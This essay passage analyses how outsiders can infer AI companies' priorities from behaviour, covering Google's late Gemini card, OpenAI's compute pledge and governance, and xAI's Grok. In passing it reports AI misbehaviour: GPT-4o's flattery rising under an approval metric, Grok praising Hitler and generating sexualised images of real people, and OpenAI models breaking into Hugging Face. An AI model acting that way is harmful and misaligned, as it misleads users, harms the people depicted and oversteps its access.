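Any record that fits a company pursuing a goal with some skill also fits a company that wants the opposite and fails in exactly the corresponding way. It also fits a company that follows a fixed routine and has a reward of zero everywhere, meaning it has no preference between outcomes.

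The table translates these pairs into the Gemini case, followed by the four explanations that people might actually believe.

| How Google turns goals into acts (planner) | What Google wants (reward) | What the late card means |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises perfectly | Precisely what it did, at every step | Google wanted a card on day 22 and got one |
| Minimises perfectly | The reverse of what it did, at every step | Google wanted everything to go otherwise and failed each time |
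| Follows a routine regardless of goals | Nothing | The card came out when the routine produced it |
| Competently | Speed more than prompt reporting | Safety reporting ranked low |
| Competently, except for slow approvals | Prompt reporting more than speed | The process failed |
| Competently, believing the model harmless | Prompt reporting when a model is dangerous | Staff saw little risk |
| Competently, believing experiments exempt | To keep its promises | Google read the commitments differently |

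### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't dismiss the first three rows by choosing the simplest account that fits. This method often works in science, where infinitely many curves pass through any set of points and scientists usually prefer the smooth one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is a standard way to formalize Occam's razor.

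They argue that any pair that fits the behaviour already contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy. The silly pairs are hardly any longer than the policy, since each consists of it plus a short instruction such as "reward whatever this policy does" or "ignore the reward and do this". A sensible account also has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes, how large the mistakes were and in what circumstances they happen, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

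Suppose that describing everything Google does takes 1,000 pages (the numbers here are invented). Adding the explanation "Google wanted all of it" takes one more line, while an account that separates what Google wanted from what it got wrong might take 1,200 pages. A reader who always prefers the shorter account will conclude that Google never makes mistakes, or never wants anything. Simplicity also doesn't help the reader choose between a sensible account and one in which Google has the opposite goals and acts against them, because reversing both adds almost nothing to the length.

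Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly pairs are close to the minimum length, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, citing the complexity of human biases and the failure of past attempts to derive goals from behaviour by a simple rule. The conjecture is persuasive, but someone could in principle find a short rule for telling mistakes from intentions.

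On their view, the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these from observation alone. People constantly apply them to one another. When a man trips on the stairs and swears, for example, we conclude without any test that he probably didn't want to fall. In the Gemini case, the assumptions might be that Google prefers making money to losing it, that it rarely fails at tasks it performs often, and that employees who give a journalist a reason are usually describing something real.

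### Beliefs and values

Even an outsider who assumes that Google acts competently still has to tell its values from its beliefs, as with the EPA's pesticide bans. Suppose that releasing a model before its card is ready brings in an extra $1 million, and that a prompt card has some chance of preventing a harm. The company goes ahead without the card if

chance of preventing the harm × value placed on preventing it < $1 million

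One company thinks the chance of the harm is 1 in 1,000 and would pay $500 million to prevent it, while another thinks the chance is 1 in 10 and would pay $5 million. Multiplying the chance by the payment gives $500,000 for each, so both launch without the card, even though the first company cares a hundred times as much about the harm. Watching more launches with different amounts of money at stake would narrow down this product, much as expensive and cheap delays put bounds on the value of testing in the previous section. But it would never separate the two factors if the company always underestimated the chance by the same proportion.

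Economists have often filled this gap by assuming that people's expectations are accurate, or at least consistent with the economist's model. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski objected that a wrong assumption about what people expect produces wrong conclusions about what they want, and he proposed asking people what they expect. Survey researchers had by then spent about a decade asking people for the percentage chance that they would lose their job or live to a certain age, and Manski concluded that people were willing and able to answer such questions. An economist can combine these answers with people's observed choices to infer their preferences with fewer assumptions.

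An AI developer's statements about risk can be useful evidence even to someone who ignores its statements about values. If the company in the example had written down a 1 in 10 chance of harm before its launch, its decision would imply that it valued preventing the harm at less than $10 million. If it had written 1 in 1,000, the limit would be $1 billion. The launch would therefore be much more damning if the company had stated the higher risk.

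Unlike a survey respondent estimating the chance of losing a job, a developer has an obvious reason to understate the danger of a product it wants to sell. Its statements about risk still have an advantage over declarations that it takes safety seriously, because outsiders can check them, for example by testing a released model for abilities the developer said it lacked. Google's report on Argon states that it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which later evidence could contradict. If a developer's estimates repeatedly erred in its favor, readers would learn to discount the next one. Readers have more reason to trust an estimate from the start if it makes the company's own decision look worse.

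Google's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its thresholds became public after the launch, when the company had a strong incentive to describe the risk as small. Test results dated before 25 March would therefore be much better evidence of what the staff believed when they released the model without a card.

### How much does the theorem matter in practice?

The impossibility result covers unrestricted hypotheses, including the perfect minimiser, which nobody judging Google takes seriously and a few weak assumptions rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that minimal assumptions and enough data will solve the problem. But the assumptions that rule out the silly pairs don't rule out any of the four real explanations, since each describes a recognisable kind of company. An outsider needs stronger assumptions to choose among those, and people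 disagree about which to make. Bankston infers from the missing reports that companies are rushing. Someone who has spent years waiting for approvals in a large firm may find the failed process just as believable on the same facts.

Stronger assumptions are also riskier. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a slightly wrong model of how someone makes decisions can lead to very large errors about what that person wants. An outsider who slightly overestimates Google's competence could be badly wrong about its goals.

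Another reply is that outsiders may not need a unique answer. A customer who only wants to know whether the next card will arrive on launch day can predict that it will without deciding why the 2025 card was late. Skalse and colleagues formalized this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). For several kinds of data, they identified the set of rewards that would produce the same data, then examined whether the differences among them affect a given use. The ambiguity does no harm if every remaining candidate leads to the same action.

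This reply works well for routine launches but badly for the most important ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the person would do in *every* situation, whereas outsiders have seen Google in only a few. If Google's tests found something alarming a week before a rival's launch, the explanations would predict different behavior. If Google ranks reporting low, it would be tempted to publish late or leave things out. If it was slow in 2025 only because it saw little risk, it should now be prompt and thorough. If it relied on its own reading of the commitments, much would depend on what it called the release. A regulator would also want to know which explanation is right before choosing a remedy, since a clear deadline would correct a lenient reading but do little about a disagreement over the danger.

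Watching a company in varied circumstances helps rule out some explanations. If we know that a person is perfectly rational, seeing them act in enough different environments reveals their reward, apart from its scale. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without that knowledge, more environments may not be enough, because the mirror-image pair fits the behavior in all of them. Google's later cards show that it can report promptly, which counts against the idea that it would never bother, but they don't show why it changed. The parliamentarians' letter made lateness embarrassing, Google may have fixed its approvals, and its staff may have been more worried about newer models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required developers to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model, so we would expect a punctual card for Argon whatever Google's priorities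 were. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence because it came before that requirement took effect, though it also came after the letter.

Google's failure to name its outside testers is more informative about its priorities than the card's lateness. Its cards became longer and more punctual between April and November 2025, but according to Mowshowitz, its documents on Gemini 3 still didn't identify the outside organisations. A failed process is a poor explanation, because a single sentence could have corrected the omission. Google may have promised the testers confidentiality, and they would know whether they had asked for it. It may also have put little value on telling the public, or decided that explaining "how" outsiders take part doesn't require saying who they are.

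## Whether a company has priorities at all: OpenAI's computing pledge

All four explanations of Google's late model card treat Google as a single decision-maker with one set of goals and beliefs. But a company consists of many people, who may want different things. OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge shows how much an outsider's conclusions about a company's priorities can depend on which of those people the outsider has in mind.

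### What OpenAI promised and what the team received

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It hoped to solve the problem in four years. In the announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the industry's word for computing power.)

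The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to a fifth of the compute. The team's share came from a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and when its researchers asked for extra capacity between budgets, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

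Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman as chief executive, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The timing the five described suggests that the team suffered because its patron, Sutskever, had lost a power struggle. If the shortage was there from the start, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the promise.

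OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work", with more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. OpenAI also said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw some merit in the move but thought the critics had good reason to be sceptical.

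After all this, it was still unclear whether the 20% pledge stood. Senator Brian Schatz (2024) and four colleagues asked OpenAI about it in a letter. According to NDTV, the company answered that it would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces a similar assurance that Altman posted on 1 August 2024. He wrote that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

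### Why nobody could check the pledge

Altman's version differs slightly from what OpenAI had said in July 2023. OpenAI then promised compute for controlling superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Altman's version counts the product work too, so OpenAI could keep this promise without adding anything for controlling superintelligence. His version may also be larger in one respect, because the 2023 pledge was for a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by that July. If OpenAI's total compute later grew tenfold, the amount pledged in 2023 would be 2% of the new total.

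The original wording was also unclear about who would get the compute and how much they would get. In one sentence, OpenAI promised it to "this effort", which seems to mean the new team. In another, OpenAI promised it to the problem as a whole, to which it expected "many teams to contribute", so giving the team less than the pledged amount wouldn't necessarily break the pledge. Readers at the time also disagreed about the amount. The South China Morning Post took it to be a fifth of the compute secured over the next four years, while the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The announcement didn't say how much compute OpenAI had.

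It also set no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The table shows how much this matters, using an invented case in which OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute and the team had received 2 of them when OpenAI disbanded the team.

| Reading of the pledge | Units due after ten months | What 2 units would amount to |
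|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 16.7 | 12% of what OpenAI owed |
| 5 units every year | 4.2 | About half |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 0.8 | More than twice what OpenAI owed |

On the last reading, nobody can show that OpenAI broke the pledge until July 2027. That reading is hard to believe, since OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year. The missing schedule is still informative, because a company that intended to give the team a fifth of its compute would eventually need to budget a specific amount, and apparently nobody at OpenAI had told the team what that amount was.

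### The people who promised and the people who refused

Leike and Sutskever, who are listed as the announcement's authors, led the team that stood to benefit from the pledge. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that it couldn't have more compute, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI published the pledge under its own name and is answerable for it. Still, "OpenAI promised the compute and then withheld it" combines the actions of different people, and possibly none of them changed their mind.

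In 1961 the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied hospitals, distinguished an organisation's official goals from its operative goals. Official goals are the general purposes stated in charters, annual reports and executives' speeches. Operative goals are the ends an organisation actually pursues through its operating policies, whatever its official goals are. Official goals are usually vague and don't settle what to do when two of them compete. Perrow argued that operative goals reflect the interests of the dominant group, and that a group tends to dominate when it controls the organisation's most critical task. For example, trustees have the most influence when a hospital badly needs donations, and doctors gain influence as its medicine becomes more specialised.

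Perrow's distinction suggests that OpenAI's quarterly compute budget is a better guide to its operative goals than its pledge. Kahn's sources said that when Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute.

Richard Cyert and James March doubted that a firm needs a single ranking of goals. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they described the firm as a coalition of people who want incompatible things and never fully settle their differences. Sales staff want to give customers whatever they ask for, and production managers want steady output. The firm pursues one goal for a while and then the other, and the conflict can persist because managers rarely consider both at once.

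OpenAI's behaviour fits this description fairly well. It attended to long-term danger in July 2023, when it was also trying to recruit safety researchers, and then to other projects when it allocated the compute. Safety came up again after the resignations, and within weeks Altman announced that he would lead a new safety committee (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). However, a company that cared only about its image might have made the same announcements at the same times. Budgets should show the difference, because a coalition that takes its goals in turn would give safety real resources when its turn came.

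### Three executives and one release

A company can also hold an incoherent position when its leaders all want the same thing. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied a case of this called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three executives agree to release a model if and only if its safeguards work and the company's tests are reliable enough to have caught any other serious danger. They then vote.

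| | Do the safeguards work? | Are the tests reliable? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive B | Yes | No | No |
| Executive C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each executive's answers are consistent, but the majority's aren't. By majority vote, the company accepts that the safeguards work and that the tests are reliable. Everyone agrees that the company should release if and only if both are true. Together, these positions imply that it should release, but the majority votes that it should not. These four positions can't all be true, so no consistent set of beliefs could lie behind the company's position.

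If every combination of answers were equally likely, this contradiction would occur about 9% of the time. Each executive can answer the first two questions in four ways, which gives 64 combinations for the three of them, and 6 of those produce the contradiction. In a very large group, the figure would approach 25%. The contradiction would occur less often among colleagues who mostly agree.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, treats all members equally, and settles every question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. The executives could vote on the safeguards and the tests and let the answers determine the release, but they would then release a model that two of the three wanted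 to hold back. They could vote only on the release, but then no majority would support any particular reason for holding the model back. They could also leave everything to the chief executive, whose views are presumably consistent, and ignore everyone else's.

In this example, an outsider could easily misread either of the first two outcomes. If the company holds the model back while saying that its safeguards work and its tests are reliable, people will wrongly suspect a hidden danger or a commercial motive. If the company releases the model and a journalist learns that two of the three executives were opposed, people will wrongly conclude that someone overruled them for money.

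Companies are hierarchies whose executives don't settle most questions by voting, so the dilemma is more relevant to boards and committees than to the refusal of a request for chips. List and Pettit also argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can have goals and beliefs of its own if it is organised to keep them consistent, for example by checking each new decision against earlier ones. To keep its compute pledge, OpenAI would have needed someone to add up what the team had received and compare it with the 20%. If Kahn's source is right that there was no clear way to calculate the 20%, nobody could have done this. The pledge could then have failed through a series of refusals that each seemed reasonable, though executives who kept refusing must have noticed the pattern.

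### What Brockman's journal adds

Musk's lawsuit shows what private documents can add. Musk, a co-founder who gave the original nonprofit $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of profiting from the abandonment of its mission. His lawyers relied heavily on the journal Brockman kept in 2017, when the founders were discussing whether to create a for-profit company. Brockman wrote in it, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified his stake is now worth almost $30 billion.

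The two sides read an entry from November 2017 differently. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose.) According to Fortune (2026), he wrote this after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer extracts and denies that anyone lied to Musk. It says Musk had demanded a commitment and Brockman was explaining why giving one would be deceptive.

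The longer extracts do help OpenAI, since Brockman also wrote "don't wanna say that we're committed", which sounds like someone deciding what not to promise. But he predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", which is much harder to explain away. Musk's filing also quoted selectively. It cited his wish for an "essentially philanthropic" organisation, but in the call notes the same sentence is about moving from a nonprofit to "B-corp or C-corp or something".

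The journal is more useful as evidence of what each founder wanted. Sutskever said that his preferences were "not set in stone". Altman mainly wanted the other two to be motivated. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", and ranked a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third. OpenAI's next steps were closer to the second choice. It says it tried for a time to raise money as a nonprofit, and it didn't set up its for-profit subsidiary until 2019, after Musk had left. A reader of the journal could have predicted that OpenAI would move toward a for-profit structure, but not reliably when.

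Private documents can be a poor guide even to what their own author will do. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever confirmed at the trial that in 2023 he had sent the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later signed a letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to save the company from destruction. The memo recorded his opinion of Altman, but anyone who used it to predict his actions would have been wrong within days.

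The trial didn't settle which reading of the journal is right. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jurors answered only questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026), so OpenAI's victory isn't evidence of whether the founders stayed true to the mission.

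For the compute pledge, the quarterly budgets and the replies to the team's requests would be more useful than a diary. They would show how much the team asked for, what reasons the company gave for each refusal, and which projects received the chips instead.

### Who can stop a release now

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure. Its business became a public benefit corporation, the kind of company the founders had called a B-corp, and the original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI's executives can hold back a model, and if they want to release it, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt the release. Altman led the committee when it was created in 2024. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported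 that he had left by that September. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's.

Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its questions had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. This sworn testimony is a rare public count of postponed launches. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Nor does a request that the executives accept show what would happen if they objected.

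Critics doubt that the committee is independent enough to insist. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff for overseeing the company. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its powers or explained what counts as a safety decision. Outsiders also don't know whether the committee had heard about earlier security failures before OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

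The two organisations also have mostly the same directors. The restructuring agreement required a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took that seat in September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment of the first year, calls this the bare minimum, since the other nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It also objects to these directors' business interests. For example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras while Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the company.

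OpenAI describes the foundation as "controlling" the company. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain argues that this description overlooks the foundation's duty to supervise the company. The agreement gives OpenAI a reasonable defence of the overlap between the boards, because the foundation and the company have the same mission, and the company's directors must consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety decisions. In theory, a director deciding on a release therefore has the same duty on both boards.

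The critics reply that people who spend the rest of their time trying to raise the company's value can't simply put that aside when a safety decision comes up. Sharing nine directors probably makes it easier for the two boards to take consistent positions, but the critics want a foundation that is willing to disagree with the company.

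## Judging a system by what it does: xAI and Grok

Outsiders who can't settle whose goals count inside a company can set intentions aside and study what the company does when something goes wrong. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations, began with this approach in the 1940s. The approach suits xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, unusually well because its chatbot, Grok, answers people in public on the social network X, which xAI bought in March 2025. Outsiders can often see the unwanted answer, the complaint and the correction, and work out how long the correction took.

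### A torpedo has a purpose and a clock doesn't

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined purpose by behaviour. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The paper proposed comparing what goes into an object with what comes out, and ignoring how it works inside. It counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as contact with a target.

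By this definition a clock has no purpose of its own. Its maker had a purpose, but the clock itself doesn't work towards any final state. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does have a purpose, because it uses signals from the ship to detect how far off course it is and steers to reduce the error. Engineers call this negative feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but they thought the concept of purpose was too useful to drop.

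A homing torpedo that turned whenever the ship turned was aiming at the ship, even if it missed. Its corrections show its purpose, while the final result can mislead. Feedback can even cause the miss. A machine that corrects too strongly will overshoot, correct back and swing wider each time, even though its goal stays the same. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with cerebellar disease, who spill a glass of water because the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth.

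### Beer's rule and the 2025 dispute

The British management consultant Stafford Beer coined the best-known slogan in cybernetics, "the purpose of a system is what it does", or POSIWID. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he applied it to things that had annoyed him. One car company moved spare parts between garages so slowly that his car developed new faults before the parts arrived. The company may have seen this as a way to tie up less money in stock, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying spare parts. He accepted that such examples could be absurd, and concluded that observers attribute purposes to systems. According to a passage that Harish quotes in *A Constructivist’s View of POSIWID* (2022), a good observer does this based on the system's actions and the state that results from them.

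Beer justified the slogan by arguing that there is no point in crediting a system with a purpose it "constantly fails" to achieve. One offensive chatbot answer or one late document doesn't meet that condition.

In April 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that the slogan is obviously false. A cancer hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can, but may cure only two thirds of them because cancer is hard to cure. The Ukrainian and Russian armies are both trying to win, though the result has been a years-long stalemate. New York runs its buses to move people around, and they emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide as a side effect. When Alexander searched X for the phrase, he found that people who applied it to an example mostly picked an institution's worst side effect and called it the institution's true purpose.

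Some readers replied that Beer's condition about constant failure makes the idea defensible. Alexander disagreed in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. He wrote that Iran's intelligence service consistently fails to stop Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. Assuming that the service is trying to stop the infiltration lets us predict that it will question security staff and intercept Israeli messages. Without that assumption, we would have no idea what it will do next. This is a good objection, and it fits the 1943 definition, under which a torpedo can have a target even if it always misses.

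The best defence of Beer's rule is Reddy's *Come On Scott Alexander*. Reddy thinks the rule works when an organisation fails because of what it rewards and punishes, and works badly when the task itself is very hard. Senior civil servants may sincerely want rapid change, but if the service rewards caution, it will get caution, and it could get something else by changing the rewards. Alexander answered that "purpose" and "goal" are synonyms, so it is plainer to say that the service has a goal and perverse incentives stop it from getting there. Much of this disagreement is about the word "purpose". The software engineer who blogs as nelhage points out that people use the rule in two ways. Some use it as advice to look at what a system actually does, for example whether a program logs a message or is merely supposed to. Others use it to infer that the people in charge intend the harm a system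 does, which takes more evidence.

One of Alexander's commenters suggested looking at whether an organisation carries on after learning the results, since doing so means tacitly accepting them. Together with Reddy's point about difficulty, this gives a version of the rule that fits Alexander's examples and doesn't treat side effects as purposes. When an organisation knows about a failure, could easily fix it and doesn't, outsiders can infer that it puts a low value on fixing it. The rule doesn't apply to the hospital or the army, because neither has an easy fix.

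Even this version can lead to the wrong conclusion. Alexander describes students who leave every term paper to the night before and get terrible grades, without secretly wanting to fail. Companies can also put things off, and incompetence could explain what happened here just as it could explain Google's late model card.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers, an American who applied control engineering to psychology, developed a way to find out what a system is keeping steady. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, described an experiment that readers could run on a home computer. Three cursors wander slowly across a screen, and a person chooses one and tries to hold it still with a handle. The position of each cursor (C) depends on a disturbance from the computer (D), which the person can't see, and on the handle (H), which moves all three cursors at once and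 the middle one in reverse:

C1 = D1 + H

C2 = D2 − H

C3 = D3 + H

If the person holds the third cursor perfectly still at the centre, C3 is 0 and so H = −D3, which means the handle's movements are a mirror image of the invisible disturbance. Powers reported a typical correlation of 0.995 between the handle and the disturbance, but only about 0.1 between the handle and the cursor the person was controlling. Successful control keeps that cursor nearly still, so a researcher looking for the cause of the handle's movements would dismiss it as irrelevant, even though keeping it still was the person's goal.

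In the foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989), the psychologist Richard Marken explains that living things produce many results and control only some of them. Powers's "test for the controlled variable" is a way to find out which:

1. Guess a quantity that the system may be keeping steady.
2. Find something that disturbs the quantity, and predict how far it would move if nothing resisted.
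3. Measure how far it actually moves.
4. If it moves much less than predicted, check that the system's own actions made the difference. If it moves as far as predicted, try another guess.

The result can be written as a rough score:

share of the disturbance cancelled = 1 − (actual change ÷ predicted change)

Suppose somebody opens a window on a cold night. Without heating, the room would cool by 8 degrees, but the boiler runs harder and the room cools by only half a degree. The heating has cancelled 1 − (0.5 ÷ 8), or 94%, of the disturbance, so temperature is a good guess at what the system controls. Fuel use is a bad guess because it rose.

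If a hot lamp is put beside the thermostat, the boiler stays off and the room gets cold, because the thermostat controls only the temperature at its own sensor. Powers's general rule is that systems control what they sense. OpenAI tracked users' approval of GPT-4o and had no measure of flattery, so it could keep approval high while the flattery got worse.

An observer has to look at effort as well as results, because a low score doesn't always mean that a system isn't working to control the quantity. If the boiler is too small, the room may cool to 14°C while the boiler runs at full power. It has cancelled only 25% of the disturbance, but its effort shows what the heating is for. The same is true of Alexander's stalemated army.

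The test works similarly for a company. A hypothetical developer plans to launch a model on 1 June after six weeks of safety testing, but its engineers deliver the model three weeks late. The developer can delay the launch to 22 June to protect the testing, or keep the original date and cut the testing in half. Its choice suggests which matters more to it, and an early delivery helps to check that guess. If the next model arrives three weeks early, a developer that cares about its planned date will keep to it, while one that simply wants to launch as soon as possible will bring the date forward.

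### What xAI corrected in 2025

xAI says that it wants Grok to seek the truth as far as possible. Critics suspect that it also wants Grok to agree with Musk. Six episodes between February 2025 and January 2026 bear on this, and all but one involved Grok's written answers.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had standing instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without approval and the company had removed it once users pointed it out. On 14 May, Grok began replying to unrelated questions by telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject that Musk, who grew up there, often raises. The replies stopped within hours. The next day xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised to publish those instructions and monitor Grok around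 the clock.

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail", accused Grok of parroting the media, and wrote that he was working on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Within days, xAI had added instructions telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

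On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, switched off Grok's written replies on X and removed the instruction about political incorrectness. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model, saying the update had been live for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts on X.

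Musk was displeased again on 10 July, when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. He apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. According to The New York Times, a new version the next day instead named low fertility rates, which have worried Musk for years.

| What people objected to | Who objected | What xAI or X did | How long it took |
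|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction protecting Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Users | Removed it | About a day |
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | Users and the press | Removed the instruction | Hours |
| Answer on political violence, June 2025 | Musk | Rewrote Grok's instructions | Over two weeks |
| Praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Users, campaigners, governments | Switched off replies, removed code | 16 hours |
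| Answer on threats to civilisation, July 2025 | Musk | Changed the answer | A day |
| Sexualised images, winter 2025–26 | Users, then governments | Restricted the feature in stages | About two weeks for the main limits |

xAI did not respond faster to Musk than to everyone else. It took more than two weeks to act on his June complaint, and less than a day to deal with the praise of Hitler. Changing a chatbot's instructions costs very little, so speed on its own reveals little about which problem mattered more.

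The direction of the changes is more informative. If xAI were changing answers to make Grok more accurate, it would need a factual reason for each change, and Musk gave none for the one in July. The biggest threat to Western civilisation is a matter of opinion, so replacing Grok's answer with one that Musk shares is hard to describe as correcting an error. The June complaint is a better case for xAI, because Musk said the answer was false and xAI's new instructions required substantiation. But most published counts of deaths from political violence supported Grok's original answer.

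The evidence fits a company that moves Grok towards Musk's politics on subjects he notices, and retreats when the result causes a scandal. A simpler theory, that xAI keeps Grok close to Musk's opinions, doesn't fit everything either. The February instruction protected Musk, and the May replies repeated one of his themes, yet xAI reversed both as soon as they became embarrassing. The New York Times also put survey questions to successive versions of Grok, and found that by 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third.

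The July episode may be an example of the overshooting that Rosenblueth and colleagues described: a push to the right, a swing much too far, a hasty correction, and another push two days later. xAI blamed faulty code, and an accident could also produce a single wild swing. But that code included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, which is very close to what Musk had been asking for. xAI's own account therefore partly supports the overshooting explanation.

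### The images, and what X chose to keep

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it generated the images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 of them were child sexual abuse material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that number from a sample, counting sexualised images that appeared to show children.

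X first warned users. At the start of January, its Safety account said people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk replied to some of the bikini pictures with laughing emojis. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general also announced an investigation, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

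Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refused illegal requests, and that xAI fixed the bug whenever somebody got around its safeguards. X may also have needed time to build a filter that could tell photographs of real people from other pictures, but it could have stopped the harm in the meantime by switching off image editing. xAI had switched off Grok's written replies within hours in July, and X could have acted just as quickly.

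X instead made the feature available to fewer people, and then removed the most damaging use after governments had intervened. A company that gives up as little as it can at each stage is behaving as if it wants to keep the feature. The failure was known, and switching the feature off would have taken little engineering work, though it may have hurt X commercially, since the images brought it attention. Le Monde reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. The delay alone can't confirm that suspicion.

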